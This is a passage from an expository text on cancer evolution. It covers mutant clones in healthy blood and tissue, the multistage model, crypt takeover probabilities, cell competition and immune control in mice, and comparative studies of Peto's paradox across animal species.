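Researchers can follow people with mutant clones in their blood for years and see who gets ill. Jaiswal, Fontanillas and colleagues (2014), in *Age-Related Clonal Hematopoiesis Associated with Adverse Outcomes*, searched for known cancer mutations in the blood of 17,182 people recruited by earlier studies for other reasons. The mutations were rare before the age of 40 but appeared in 9.5 per cent of people in their seventies and 18.4 per cent of those aged 90 or over. People with a mutation were 11 times as likely to develop a blood cancer, but their risk was only about 0.5 per cent a year.

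The share of people found to have clones depends on how small a clone the method can detect. Jaiswal and colleagues could typically find a mutation only if at least about 7 per cent of blood cells had it. Lawson and colleagues used a more sensitive method on 371 blood samples and found an average of 12 protein-changing mutations per person across 14 driver genes. Most of these mutations were in fewer than one cell in 500. Nearly every older person probably has some mutant clones in the blood, and the earlier surveys counted only people in whom a clone had grown large.

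Known cancer genes explain only a minority of the large clones. Mitchell, Spencer Chapman and colleagues (2022), in *Clonal dynamics of haematopoiesis across the human lifespan*, grew 3,579 colonies from single blood-forming cells of ten people and sequenced each colony's whole genome. They used the mutations that colonies shared to work out how the cells were related. In adults under 65, no clone supplied as much as 2 per cent of the blood. In people over 75, between 12 and 18 clones together supplied 30 to 60 per cent, and only 22 per cent of these clones had a known driver mutation. Most of the clones had started to expand before the person was 40. In simulations, a steady supply of moderately advantageous mutations was enough to produce the sudden change in old age. The mutants in the first section's worked example followed a similar pattern, staying rare for a hundred rounds before taking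 over.

Some of the unexplained clones may have mutations in genes that nobody had linked to blood clones. Bernstein, Spencer Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of somatic mutations in whole blood from 200,618 individuals*, identified 17 more genes under selection.

Genovese, Kähler and colleagues (2014), in *Clonal Hematopoiesis and Blood-Cancer Risk Inferred from Blood DNA Sequence*, sequenced blood from 12,380 Swedes and checked national medical records for up to seven years. Of the 31 people who received a first diagnosis of blood cancer more than six months after giving blood, 13 already had a detectable clone when they gave it. One of these people gave blood 34 months before a diagnosis of leukaemia. In that sample, 24 per cent of the sequencing reads at one position in *TP53* were mutant. By diagnosis this had risen to 86 per cent, and the cells had gained and lost large pieces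 of several chromosomes.

Blood clones may cause harm without becoming cancers. Jaiswal and colleagues found that people with a mutation were twice as likely to develop coronary heart disease and 40 per cent more likely to die during follow-up. Genovese and colleagues found the same increase in deaths, but attributed it to cancer and to higher rates of smoking among people with clones. These two studies therefore don't establish how much of the harm other than cancer is caused by the clones themselves.

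### Why so few clones become cancer

One explanation is containment, in which the body keeps mutant cells from forming a harmful growth without necessarily removing them. The other is that most clones lack further mutations that a cancer needs.

The second explanation goes back to the multistage model, which the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll proposed in 1954 to explain why many cancers become so much more common with age. Suppose that a cell turns cancerous only after $k$ changes, which happen in a fixed order at small constant rates $u_1$ to $u_k$. The chance that a given cell has gone through the first $k-1$ changes by age $t$ is roughly $u_1u_2\cdots u_{k-1}\,t^{k-1}/(k-1)!$. Multiplying by the rate of the last change and by the number of cells, $N$, gives the incidence, which is the number of new cancers per person per year:

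$$I(t) \approx \frac{N\,u_1u_2\cdots u_k}{(k-1)!}\;t^{\,k-1}$$

Only $t$ varies with age, so incidence rises as age to the power $k-1$. With six steps, incidence at age 70 would be $2^5$, or 32, times what it is at age 35. If a single change were enough, incidence would be the same at every age. Armitage and Doll estimated that six or seven steps would account for the rise they saw.

If cancer takes six steps, healthy tissue should contain many cells that have taken one or two, so the clones fit the model well. But the steepness of the curve is weak evidence about the number of mutations. Martincorena and colleagues noted in 2017 that a slow step need not be a mutation, and that some driver mutations may not be slow steps. They counted an average of about four driver mutations per tumour, including only the most common type, single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA. The average was below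 one in thyroid and testicular cancers and above ten in colorectal cancers. Growing clones also make the curve steeper, because they provide more cells in which later mutations can occur, so fewer steps could produce the same rise.

In the genes sequenced in the 2015 skin study, normal cells had an average of 0.27 driver mutations and squamous skin cancers had about 2.7. This difference suggests that normal cells have too few mutations to be cancers, but the number of mutations can't be the whole explanation. If drivers struck cells independently, about one normal cell in 370 would have three or more, which is hundreds or thousands of cells in every square centimetre of skin. Martincorena and colleagues did find clones with two or three drivers that were not cancers, so at least the type or combination of mutations must matter as well.

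Some of the changes found in cancers seem to be missing from normal tissue. Around 31 per cent of squamous skin cancers have a mutation in *CDKN2A*, the gene for p16, but the skin study found no sign of selection for such mutations in normal skin. In the cheek swabs, mutations in *HLA-A*, which can hide a cell from the immune system, gave no clear advantage either. These mutations probably help a cell only after it has changed in other ways. Gains and losses of large pieces of chromosome are also rare in the normal oesophagus but typical of its cancers.

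The size of the clones is evidence of containment. In the eyelids, clones with *TP53* mutations averaged 0.33 square millimetres, only about twice the size of clones with silent mutations, even though selection for *TP53* mutations was strong. They must have grown quickly at first and then slowed. The cheek swabs show the same pattern across ages. The total share of mutant cells rose steadily as new clones appeared, but the largest clone in each person grew slowly or not at all. In blood, by contrast, the largest clones grew almost exponentially with age.

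The two explanations work together, because a small clone has few cells in which the next mutation could occur. In a simple six-step model, if every intermediate clone were ten times as large, cancer would be 100,000 times as common. Containment may therefore prevent cancer mainly by making further mutations unlikely.

Blood has less containment of this kind, so avoiding cancer there probably depends more on further mutations being rare. Of the 746 people in whom Jaiswal and colleagues found mutations, 693 had only one, whereas patients with acute myeloid leukaemia typically have mutations in five of the recurrently affected genes. The pool of blood stem cells is also fairly small. By Mitchell and colleagues' estimate, even a clone that has taken over half of the pool contains at most about 100,000 long-lived cells in which later mutations could occur.

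### What the clones mean for the three views of cancer

These studies provide the best evidence of selection for the view that cancer is cheating. Earlier surveys had inferred an advantage from the appearance of a lump, while these studies measured it in tissue that looked normal. But they also show that cells can have a large advantage over their neighbours for decades without causing cancer. The cheating view therefore has to explain what else distinguishes the few dangerous clones, since harmless clones also outgrow their neighbours.

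These clones don't affect Gardner's argument that cancer cells are not cheats, because the clones die with the body, as tumours do. Mutation patterns give some support to Germain's doubts about how far selection shapes cancer cells. In the evolution of species, selection removes most mutations that alter proteins, and the ratio between two kinds of gut bacteria is about 0.06. In cancers and healthy human tissues, the overall ratio is close to 1, so cell lineages keep nearly all of their mutations, good or bad, and selection acts strongly on only a few genes. A useful loss such as a broken *NOTCH1* can spread through a population like that, but the population is poorly suited to building complex new adaptations.

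The limits on clone size in skin and mouth give the tissue view some support, because they suggest that surrounding tissue may restrain mutant cells. The *TP53* figures count against it. If mutations were only by-products of disordered tissue, it would be hard to explain why over 90 per cent of squamous cancers of the oesophagus have a *TP53* mutation when only 5 to 10 per cent of the normal cells around them do. It would be even harder to explain the leukaemia that grew from an earlier *TP53* clone.

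### Whether a harmless clone is a cheater

Sequencing shows that *NOTCH1* mutants, as a group, have the advantage that a cheater needs. It is less certain that they also break a shared rule. *NOTCH1* normally helps cells in the oesophagus to mature, and Martincorena and colleagues suggest that losing it makes cells more likely to divide instead, which would break the rule on division of labour. But they infer this from the gene's known role and from experiments in mice. The human tissue looked normal even where most of the cells were mutants, so enough cells must still have been maturing to maintain it.

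These clones are probably cheaters, since the definition doesn't require harm to the body, but they are unusually mild ones. Once they fill the lining, they have no ordinary neighbours left to outgrow, and the body may even benefit if they displace cells that are more likely to turn cancerous. For the blood clones with no known driver, nobody can yet name a rule the cells have broken. Some may simply have won the ordinary cell competition in healthy tissue, so "expanding clone" is the safer description.

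## How tissues hold mutant cells in check

In the eyelid biopsies, clones with *TP53* mutations had a strong advantage, yet they were only about twice the size of clones with silent mutations. Something in the skin must have slowed them down, but sequencing human tissue can't identify it. In mice, researchers can put a chosen mutation into single cells, label the cells' descendants and see how the surrounding tissue affects them.

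### Small compartments in the gut

Gut stem cells live in separate crypts. In the mouse small intestine, each crypt has about 16 stem cells at its base, packed between Paneth cells, which help keep them immature (Snippert, Schepers and colleagues, 2013, *Biased competition between Lgr5 intestinal stem cells driven by oncogenic mutation*). Room beside the Paneth cells is limited, so when one stem cell divides, it can push another out of contact with them. The displaced cell then matures and leaves the crypt. By chance, some lines of stem cells grow and others shrink until all the stem cells in the crypt descend from one.

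*Patterns of Proliferative Activity in the Colonic Crypt Determine Crypt Stability* models a column of crypt cells in which only a mutation in the stem cell can take over, which supports John Cairns's point about the conveyor belt. Stem cells at the edge of the group are less likely to pass on a mutation, because they are more likely to be pushed out. Kozar, Morrissey and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous clonal labeling reveals small numbers of functional stem cells*, estimated from the spread of mutations that each crypt has only five to seven working stem cells.

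The chance that a mutant takes over a crypt follows from a standard model, the Moran process, in which one cell reproduces whenever another dies. Suppose a crypt has $N$ working stem cells, and when a mutant and a normal cell compete for a place, the mutant is $r$ times as likely to win. Let $p_i$ be the chance that $i$ mutants eventually fill the crypt. The next change adds a mutant with probability $r/(1+r)$ and removes one with probability $1/(1+r)$, which gives

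$$p_{i+1}-p_i=\frac{1}{r}\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

Each additional mutant therefore raises the chance of takeover by $1/r$ times as much as the one before. With no mutants the chance is 0, and with $N$ it is 1, so the $N$ increases add up to 1:

$$p_1\left(1+\frac{1}{r}+\dots+\frac{1}{r^{N-1}}\right)=1 \quad\text{and so}\quad p_1=\frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^N}$$

If the mutation makes no difference, then $r$ is 1, all the increases are equal, and the chance is $1/N$. Renton and Page use the same baseline in *Evolution of cooperation on an epithelium* (2018) to judge whether selection favours a mutant in a sheet of cells.

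| Mutant's relative success ($r$) | Chance of takeover with 7 stem cells | Chance of takeover with 1,000 stem cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 33% |
| 2.6 | 62% | 62% |

Small crypts protect a tissue by limiting the size of a mutant clone. A clone that takes over a crypt has seven stem cells in which the next mutation could occur, while one that took over an undivided pool would have a thousand. A crypt's small size does nothing to stop a mutant with a large advantage from taking it over. A mutant with a 50 per cent advantage is even slightly more likely to take over seven stem cells than a thousand.

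Small crypts also have a drawback, as the top row of the table shows. With so few cells, even a harmful mutation can take over a crypt by chance. *The evolution of metapopulation dynamics and the number of stem cells* points out that this applies to mutations that make a cell less fit and to those that raise its mutation rate. A body with small crypts therefore limits fast-growing mutants but accumulates more damaged crypts.

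Snippert and colleagues measured the odds by switching on an overactive form of *Kras*, the mouse gene for the KRAS protein, in scattered stem cells and marking each of these cells and its descendants with a fluorescent colour. After three days, 21 per cent of the mutant lines had no stem cells left, compared with 34 per cent of normal lines. Within two weeks, mutants had filled many crypts, while no normal line had filled one. The researchers estimated from the growth of the clones that mutants replaced normal neighbours about 2.6 times as often as normal cells replaced mutants. With the eight working stem cells they assumed, the formula gives a mutant a 62 per cent chance of takeover. Their own figure was about 65 per cent, four to five times the chance of a normal cell. Faster division seems to explain most of the mutants' advantage.

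So even a powerful cancer mutation disappears from a crypt about one time in three. Vermeulen and colleagues (2013), in *Defining stem cell dynamics in models of intestinal tumor initiation*, also found that normal stem cells often replaced mutant ones, and that any advantage the mutants had depended on the mutation and the state of the gut. According to *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*, their data suggest that losing one copy of *Apc* puts a stem cell at a slight disadvantage. Losing that copy is often the first step towards colon cancer, so the mutation must usually spread through a crypt by luck. *Stem cells in homeostasis and cancer of the gut* reports that mutations in the gene for p53 made a stem cell more likely to take over a crypt only when the gut was inflamed.

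Crypts do not confine mutant cells completely, because a crypt can split in two. Snippert and colleagues measured how often this happens by looking for neighbouring crypts of the same colour, using pairs of different colours to estimate how many matches arose by chance. About 1 per cent of normal crypts split every eight weeks, compared with about 30 per cent of *Kras* mutant crypts. After 16 weeks, some mutant patches contained eight crypts. If the rates stayed constant, one mutant crypt would become about six in a year, while a normal crypt would most likely not have split.

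### Competition between mutant clones

The oesophagus has no crypts to confine a clone. Its dividing cells form one continuous layer at the bottom of the lining, and their mature daughters move to the surface and fall off. On average, each division produces one cell that keeps dividing and one that matures. A mutation that raises the share of daughters that keep dividing lets a clone spread sideways until it meets other clones that compete equally well.

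Many such clones together can limit the spread of a dangerous one. *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* describes an experiment in which researchers switched on a p53 mutation in some cells of the mouse oesophagus. In otherwise healthy mice, the mutants covered most of the lining within a year. In mice that had first drunk a carcinogen, which produced many other mutant clones, the p53 mutants covered only 5.5 per cent of the lining.

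Physical crowding may help too, and could explain the stalled *TP53* clones in human eyelids. Murai and colleagues (2018), in *Epidermal Tissue Adapts to Restrain Progenitors Carrying Clonal p53 Mutations*, found that p53 mutants in mouse skin spread much more slowly after 24 weeks, by which time the bottom-layer cells were more tightly packed. The mutants apparently still divided as fast, but more of their daughter cells matured. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of the crowding or because the mutants had fewer normal neighbours left to displace.

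Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, tested whether mutant clones can remove tumours as well as hold back other clones. For eight weeks they gave mice drinking water containing diethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen found in tobacco smoke. At intervals afterwards they stained the whole lining of the oesophagus and counted the tumours, the smallest of which had about 20 cells.

| Time after the carcinogen | Mice | Tumours found | Tumours per mouse |
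|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4 | 588 | 147 |
| 1 month | 5 | 408 | 82 |
| 3 months | 3 | 73 | 24 |
| 6 months | 5 | 92 | 18 |
| 12 months | 4 | 58 | 15 |
| 18 months | 6 | 42 | 7 |

The researchers had to kill each mouse to count its tumours, so they compared different animals and never saw an individual tumour disappear. But a fall of 90 per cent within a year is too large for differences between mice to explain.

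They then looked for the cause. None of the 23 tumours they checked for cell suicide contained a dying cell, and tumour cells divided at a normal rate. Mice that lacked a working immune system lost tumours as fast as other mice. With these explanations ruled out, the researchers tested whether neighbouring cells were removing the tumours. Ten days after the carcinogen, they created highly competitive clones by blocking Notch signalling in scattered cells. Twenty days later, these mice had fewer tumours than untreated ones, and the more of the lining the new clones covered, the more tumours had disappeared. Across nine mice, the area covered accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in tumour loss. In the reverse experiment, a drug blocked Notch signalling in every cell, which removed the mutant clones' advantage over the tumours, and more tumours survived.

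Most of the winning clones in this tissue, in mice and in people, have lost *NOTCH1*. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023) found, in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, that mouse cells that had lost one copy of the gene outgrew their neighbours, and cells that had lost both did so faster. More of the mutants' daughter cells kept dividing and fewer matured, although the mutants divided no more often than normal cells. Normal cells next to clones that had lost both copies matured and left the bottom layer early, which made room for the mutants.

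Once the mutants had filled the lining, they went back to producing dividing and maturing cells in equal numbers. After a year the lining's thickness, cell density and rate of division were all normal. The human data had left it unclear whether *NOTCH1* mutants break a rule, but these experiments suggest that they break the one on division of labour, though only while they have normal neighbours to displace. *Cell competition* reports a similar result for another mutation that blocks Notch signalling. The mutants replaced every normal cell in the oesophagus, and a year or more later the mice were healthy and had no tumours there.

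Abby and colleagues also tested whether losing *Notch1* protects against cancer. They deleted one or both copies of the gene from the whole lining, then gave the mice the same carcinogen and the drug sorafenib, which together produce more advanced growths. After 28 weeks, the 12 mice without *Notch1* had about as many tumours as the 11 mice with both copies, but their tumours were significantly smaller and had fewer dividing cells. An antibody that blocks the NOTCH1 protein also kept tumours smaller in normal mice. These results help explain why *NOTCH1* mutations are so much rarer in human oesophageal cancers than in the healthy lining.

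One of Colom and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. More than 98 per cent of the tumours that survived for a year had a mutation in *Notch1*, *Atp2a2* or both, and selection had favoured mutations in each gene. Abby and colleagues found *Notch1* mutations less often in tumours than in the surrounding tissue. Both findings could be right if a *Notch1* mutation helps a tiny tumour survive among competitive neighbours but slows its growth later. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* describes a related proposal, that many tumour mutations mainly hide a weakness that would otherwise cause neighbouring cells to eliminate the tumour.

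Abby and colleagues suggest blocking NOTCH1 to prevent oesophageal cancer. However, in Colom and colleagues' mice, blocking Notch signalling everywhere allowed small tumours to survive that would otherwise have disappeared. The treatments differ because Abby and colleagues' antibody blocks only NOTCH1, but a drug that slows established tumours might still help new ones survive.

### Why some early tumours survive

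Competition explains why most of these tumours vanish, but not how the rest survive among the same neighbours. Skrupskelyte, Rojo Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Precancerous niche remodelling dictates nascent tumour persistence*, found part of the explanation in the tissue beneath the tumours. Ten days after mice received the same carcinogen, 199 of 296 tumours lay on ordinary-looking tissue. Under the other 97, fibroblasts had gathered and begun to form a nest of matrix rich in fibronectin, a protein that tissues use to repair wounds. Eight months later, 65 of 79 tumours had a nest. The number of tumours with nests had stayed about the same, while most of the others had disappeared.

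The nest forms because some tumour cells show a stress response and release growth factors that attract fibroblasts. The fibroblasts lay down fibronectin, which makes the tumour cells divide more. Blocking either the receptor for the growth factors or the assembly of fibronectin into fibres reduced the number of tumours with nests.

Skrupskelyte and colleagues also removed tumours from the underlying stroma and replaced them with healthy lining from mice that had never received the carcinogen. The healthy cells took on a tumour-like shape and divided about as fast as cells in early tumours. In Sonnenschein and Soto's similar rat experiment, the carcinogen could have caused mutations in the stroma. Skrupskelyte's team checked for this in their mice by sequencing 192 cancer-related genes, and found no more mutations in the tumours' stroma than in untreated tissue. Altered stroma can therefore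 make healthy cells behave like tumour cells, at least while they remain in contact with it.

But the nest doesn't seem to start the process. When the researchers used a drug to scar the tissue of mice that had received no carcinogen, the lining showed almost no stress response. The fibroblasts apparently react to cells that the carcinogen has already damaged.

The two studies differ on how many tumours disappear. Skrupskelyte and colleagues estimate that more than a third do. If the number of tumours with nests really stayed constant, their counts imply about 60 per cent, and Colom and colleagues' counts imply 90 per cent. The human evidence is thinner and comes from early oesophageal cancers in a handful of patients. These had the same stressed cells, with fibroblasts or fibronectin nearby. All of them had already survived, so they can't show whether human tumours without nests tend to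 disappear.

### Correction and expulsion by neighbours

Normal cells can also get rid of mutants. Valentina Greco's laboratory at Yale uses a laser microscope to image the same patch of skin in a living mouse repeatedly over days or weeks. The laboratory's *Epithelial Tolerance* reports that normal cells eliminate mutant neighbours and cause abnormal growths to shrink, without inflammation. In 2017 the laboratory showed that healthy skin cells surround such growths and expel them.

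Hemalatha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolic rewiring in skin epidermis drives tolerance to oncogenic mutations*, followed one of these contests. They switched on a permanently active form of β-catenin in about 80 per cent of the stem cells in the skin's bottom layer. By day 15, growths several cells thick were pushing down into the tissue below. Between days 5 and 10, however, the mutants lost space in the bottom layer as normal cells, initially the minority, spread along it. The mutants above them matured on their way to the surface. The laboratory had earlier found that normal cells help to eliminate such mutants from the growths over months.

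The outcome depends on the mutation. Skin cells with an overactive *Hras*, a close relative of *Kras*, displaced normal cells instead, but they fitted into the tissue and its structure stayed normal. The *Hras* and β-catenin mutations both quickly changed how the cells used glucose. The difference from normal neighbours persisted in the β-catenin mutants but soon disappeared in the *Hras* mutants. Metformin, a common diabetes drug that affects glucose use, reversed both outcomes. The drug could therefore help normal skin resist *Hras* mutants but also stop the skin from removing β-catenin mutants.

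*Injury prevents Ras mutant cell expansion in mosaic skin* reports that after an injury, normal cells next to *Ras* mutants divided more than they otherwise would, which stopped the mutants from expanding. The rapid division that a wound calls for might be expected to help the mutants instead. The skin's structure broke down during repair only when nearly all the cells in the bottom layer were mutants, so a minority of normal cells was enough to preserve it.

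A tissue can remove a single cell by extrusion, in which the cell's neighbours tighten around it and squeeze it out of the layer. In 2009 Catherine Hogan, Yasuyuki Fujita and colleagues switched on an overactive RAS protein in scattered cells within a sheet of dog kidney cells. The normal cells pushed many of the altered ones out of the top of the sheet. When every cell in the sheet was altered, the cells stayed where they were. Extrusion therefore depended on the presence of normal neighbours as well as on the altered cells' own defect.

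Healthy tissues use the same process for routine maintenance. Csikász-Nagy and colleagues note that cells drop out of crowded sheets even when all the cells are identical. A cell that leaves through the top of the gut lining is lost with the gut's contents, whereas one that leaves through the bottom ends up inside the body, where it might survive.

Tissues usually expel cells without killing them. In embryos, the losers of cell competition mostly die by apoptosis, but *Cell competition in primary and metastatic colorectal cancer* reports that in adult tissues they often mature instead. A stem cell that matures leaves no lasting descendants, so its lineage ends as it would if the cell had died.

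### Killer cells and how tumours escape them

Neighbouring cells respond to differences in growth and behaviour, while the immune system can respond to the mutations themselves, through the protein fragments that HLA proteins display on a cell's surface. Each killer T cell has receptors that fit a narrow range of fragments. While T cells develop in the thymus, most of those that bind strongly to the body's normal fragments die, so the survivors generally ignore healthy cells. A mutation can create a fragment that was never present in the thymus. An activated killer T cell that binds this fragment releases proteins that enter the target cell and trigger apoptosis.

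These T cells can't detect a tumour cell that has lost its HLA proteins, but natural killer cells, another kind of immune cell, sometimes can. Natural killer cells tend to attack cells that display too little HLA or that carry certain proteins made under stress.

In 2001 Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues tested how much this protects mice. They injected a carcinogen into normal mice and into immune-deficient mice that could not make T cells or B cells. Tumours formed in 11 of 57 normal mice and in 30 of 52 immune-deficient mice. They then transplanted tumours from both groups into new, normal mice. Tumours from normal mice grew again, but the new hosts rejected about 40 per cent of those from immune-deficient mice.

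The transplants show how escape evolves. In a normal mouse, the immune system kills many tumour cells, leaving those it can't recognise to multiply. Besides losing HLA, tumour cells can stop making the protein that contains the telltale fragment. Many also display PD-L1, a protein healthy cells use to calm T cells and prevent damage to normal tissue. Drugs that block this signal have produced remissions lasting years in some people with advanced melanoma. In those patients, T cells able to attack the tumour must already have been present but restrained.

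Organ transplant recipients take drugs that suppress their immune system, which makes them the closest human equivalent of the immune-deficient mice. In 2011 Eric Engels and colleagues linked records of about 175,000 transplants in the United States to cancer registries and found that recipients had about twice the cancer rate of the general population. Kaposi sarcoma was about 60 times as common and non-Hodgkin lymphoma more than seven times as common, but breast and prostate cancer were no more common than usual.

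Viruses cause Kaposi sarcoma and many of the lymphomas in transplant recipients, so immunosuppressive drugs promote these cancers partly by weakening control of infection. Some of the drugs also make skin cells more vulnerable to sunlight, which adds to recipients' high rate of skin cancer. If killer cells regularly destroyed early breast and prostate cancers, suppressing those cells should make the cancers more common, but recipients' records show no clear increase. The records suggest that the immune system prevents some cancers and does little against the early stages of others.

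The immune system can also restrain a cancer that it hasn't eliminated. In one case from Scotland, two people received kidneys from a donor who had had a melanoma removed 16 years earlier and seemed to be cured. Both recipients developed melanoma from the donor's cells. Some of these cells must have survived in the donor all that time without forming a noticeable tumour, and they grew once they were in people with suppressed immune systems.

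Killer cells seem to matter less at the very beginning, at least in the oesophagus. Skrupskelyte and colleagues confirmed that early tumours fared the same in mice with and without a working immune system. Immune cells gathered in larger numbers only as tumours progressed. Similarly, in the cheek swabs, mutations that can hide a cell from the immune system gave no clear advantage, so the immune system apparently puts little pressure on clones in normal tissue.

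### Cheaters that protect the body

Mutant cells with a disabled *Notch1* gene are cheaters, because they gain at their neighbours' expense and break a rule in doing so. They also belong to a class of mutants that pushes early tumours out of the mouse oesophagus, and they occupy space that p53 mutants might otherwise take. If human tissues work the same way, a treatment that cleared only the *NOTCH1*-mutant clones from a person's oesophagus could raise the risk of cancer.

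This doesn't fit the usual account in which cooperation keeps the body healthy and cheating endangers it. Supporters of the cheating view can reply that their definition never required harm, and that the protection is a by-product of mutants taking over space that a tumour happens to occupy. But the best competitor in a tissue isn't necessarily safe. In human skin, *NOTCH1* mutations are more common in cancers than in normal cells, so the same cheater may be protective in one organ and dangerous in another. Whether a cell cheats is therefore a poor guide to whether removing it would help. It would be more useful to know what the cell displaces and what would replace it.

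These experiments favour the signalling view. Normal neighbours shrink growths whose driver mutation is still active, and an altered stroma makes healthy cells behave like a tumour. But mutations still matter a great deal, since in the same skin normal cells outcompete β-catenin mutants but lose to *Hras* mutants. Bertolaso and Dieli's compromise, that the state of the tissue determines whether a mutation can spread, fits these results better than either view alone.

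The two views may often describe the same event. In Csikász-Nagy and colleagues' model, cheating cells avoid the fitness loss that comes from sending signals or responding to them. Losing *NOTCH1* is close to a literal example, because the protein is a receptor for signals from adjacent cells. A cell that loses it stops receiving those signals and gains an advantage, although the advantage comes from producing more dividing daughters, not from avoiding a fitness loss.

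## Whether animals evolved defences against cancer

Small crypts, competitive neighbours and killer cells all hold mutant cells in check, but a body might have them for other reasons. Killer cells, for example, also fight viruses. If selection between organisms built defences specifically against cancer, those defences should be strongest in the species with the most cells and the longest lives. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed a sign of this pattern. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet the two species don't differ enormously in their chances of developing cancer (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017, *Peto's Paradox*). Biologists call this mismatch Peto's paradox.

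### How risk would grow with size and lifespan

Suppose every cell in every animal has the same small chance, $p$, of starting a cancer during the animal's life. An animal with $N$ cells avoids cancer only if all of them do, so its risk is

$$R = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If a mouse has a risk of 1 per cent, an animal with $m$ times as many cells has a risk of $1-0.99^m$.

| Cells compared with a mouse | Lifetime risk of cancer |
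|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A longer life greatly increases the expected number of cancers. In Armitage and Doll's model with six steps, the number of new cancers per year rises as the fifth power of age, so the lifetime total rises as the sixth. Living 30 times as long multiplies that total by $30^6$, or 729 million, before counting the effect of any extra cells.

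Evolution could close that gap with much smaller cuts in each of the six rates, because the expected number of cancers depends on their product. Halving every rate, for example, cuts the expected number 64-fold. A 30-fold cut in each rate would cancel out the longer life, and a further 3.2-fold cut in each would cancel out the thousandfold increase in cells.

Longer-lived mammals seem to have evolved lower mutation rates. In 2022 Alex Cagan and colleagues sequenced colon crypts from 16 mammal species. *From mice to humans* reports that the longer-lived species gained far fewer mutations per year, and that all of them ended life with similar totals. *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* cites an estimate that elephants, which have about 100 times as many cells as humans, would need a mutation rate only 2.17 times lower to offset the added cancer risk.

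A difference that small might not need a special adaptation. Large animals use less energy per gram than small ones, and using energy produces chemicals that damage DNA. Metabolic rate rises roughly as body mass to the power of three quarters, so an animal 1,000 times as heavy uses about 5.6 times less energy per gram. If mutation rates fell in proportion, that would more than offset the extra cells. *Resolving Peto's paradox* treats this as a serious alternative to the idea that large animals evolved better defences. The paradox alone therefore can't show that any defence evolved by selection.

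Taller people get more cancer than shorter people, and larger dogs get more than smaller dogs. Defences are much the same within a species, so extra cells seem to add risk, and something must offset that risk in larger species.

### What post-mortems of animals have found

Testing the paradox requires cancer rates for many separate species, so the older zoo figure of 2.8 per cent for all mammals combined can't be used. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues compared 832 post-mortems from 36 mammal species and found no link between cancer and either size or lifespan. *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals* also found no such link in 29 species, although species with larger litters had more malignant tumours.

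Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used far more data, with records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species and post-mortem results for 11,840 of them. The records listed cancer only if a pathologist thought it had contributed to the death. For animals with the same life expectancy, the estimated risk of dying of cancer fell slightly with size, from 3.8 per cent at one kilogram to 2.9 per cent at about a tonne, but the trend was not statistically significant. Doubling a species' adult life expectancy was associated with a 25 per cent rise in risk, also not significant, whereas the six-step model predicts a 64-fold rise in cancers. Diet had a clearer effect than size. Mammals that often eat other mammals died of cancer more often than those that rarely do, perhaps because they catch cancer-causing viruses from their prey.

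Zachary Compton's team then gathered 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) reports that larger species had more tumours. They also had more malignant tumours, but only when the analysis adjusted for length of pregnancy, because species with long pregnancies tend to be large and to get less cancer. The effects were small. The share of animals with any tumour rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass, according to AACR's *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrate Species Decreases With Gestation Time*. A preliminary version of the study (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) put the rise for malignant tumours at about 0.7 points, or less than 4 points between a mouse and an elephant.

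Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reanalysed 263 of these species and declared the paradox false. They modelled the number of malignant tumours in each species directly, because a percentage based on 20 animals is unreliable. If one animal in ten has cancer, 20 post-mortems would show none about 12 per cent of the time. Among birds and mammals, the number of malignant tumours rose as body mass to the power of 0.126, so an animal 1,000 times as heavy would have about 2.4 times as many (plausible range 1.2 to 4.6).

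Whether that refutes Peto's paradox depends on how the paradox is defined. Butler and colleagues took it to mean that size and cancer are unrelated, and they found a relation. *Paradoxical indeed*, a reply by Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), objects that the paradox was always about how much cancer increases with size. Simons (2025) makes the same point in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. They are right, because a 2.4-fold increase where the simplest model predicts a 1,000-fold one leaves nearly all of the puzzle unexplained. But Butler and colleagues are also right that larger animals get more cancer.

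The data may not be good enough to settle even whether cancer becomes more or less common with body size. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed both large collections. In mammals, malignant tumours became slightly more common with size, while deaths from cancer became slightly less common. Perhaps a tumour has to grow larger to kill a larger animal, or zoos take better care of elephants than of mice. The team then shuffled the numbers of post-mortems among species 50 times, keeping each species' cancer rate the same. The link between size and malignant tumours was significant in 42 of the 50 runs, and the link between size and deaths in 45 or 30, depending on how they measured deaths. All these animals also lived in captivity, where food, infections and exercise differ from the conditions in which their defences evolved.

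Butler and colleagues also found more direct evidence of evolved defences: birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly have fewer malignant tumours than others of the same size today. In their model, this history is associated with a 56 per cent lower cancer rate in the Asian elephant, which is the rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size. They infer that lineages that quickly became larger also evolved better control over cell growth. Compton, Vincze and colleagues reply that the measure counts decreases in size as well as increases, and that defences might lag behind when size increases quickly. A lineage that shrank might also keep the strong defences of its larger ancestors. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* explores this idea for birds. The correlation is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the size change or the better defences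 came first.

### Elephants, whales and naked mole-rats

According to *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology*, about 96 per cent of elephants would be expected to develop cancer if they had only human defences. Records of 644 captive elephants suggest that about 5 per cent die of it, compared with up to 25 per cent of humans. How many Asian elephants have a malignant tumour is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 0.4 to 14.6 per cent.

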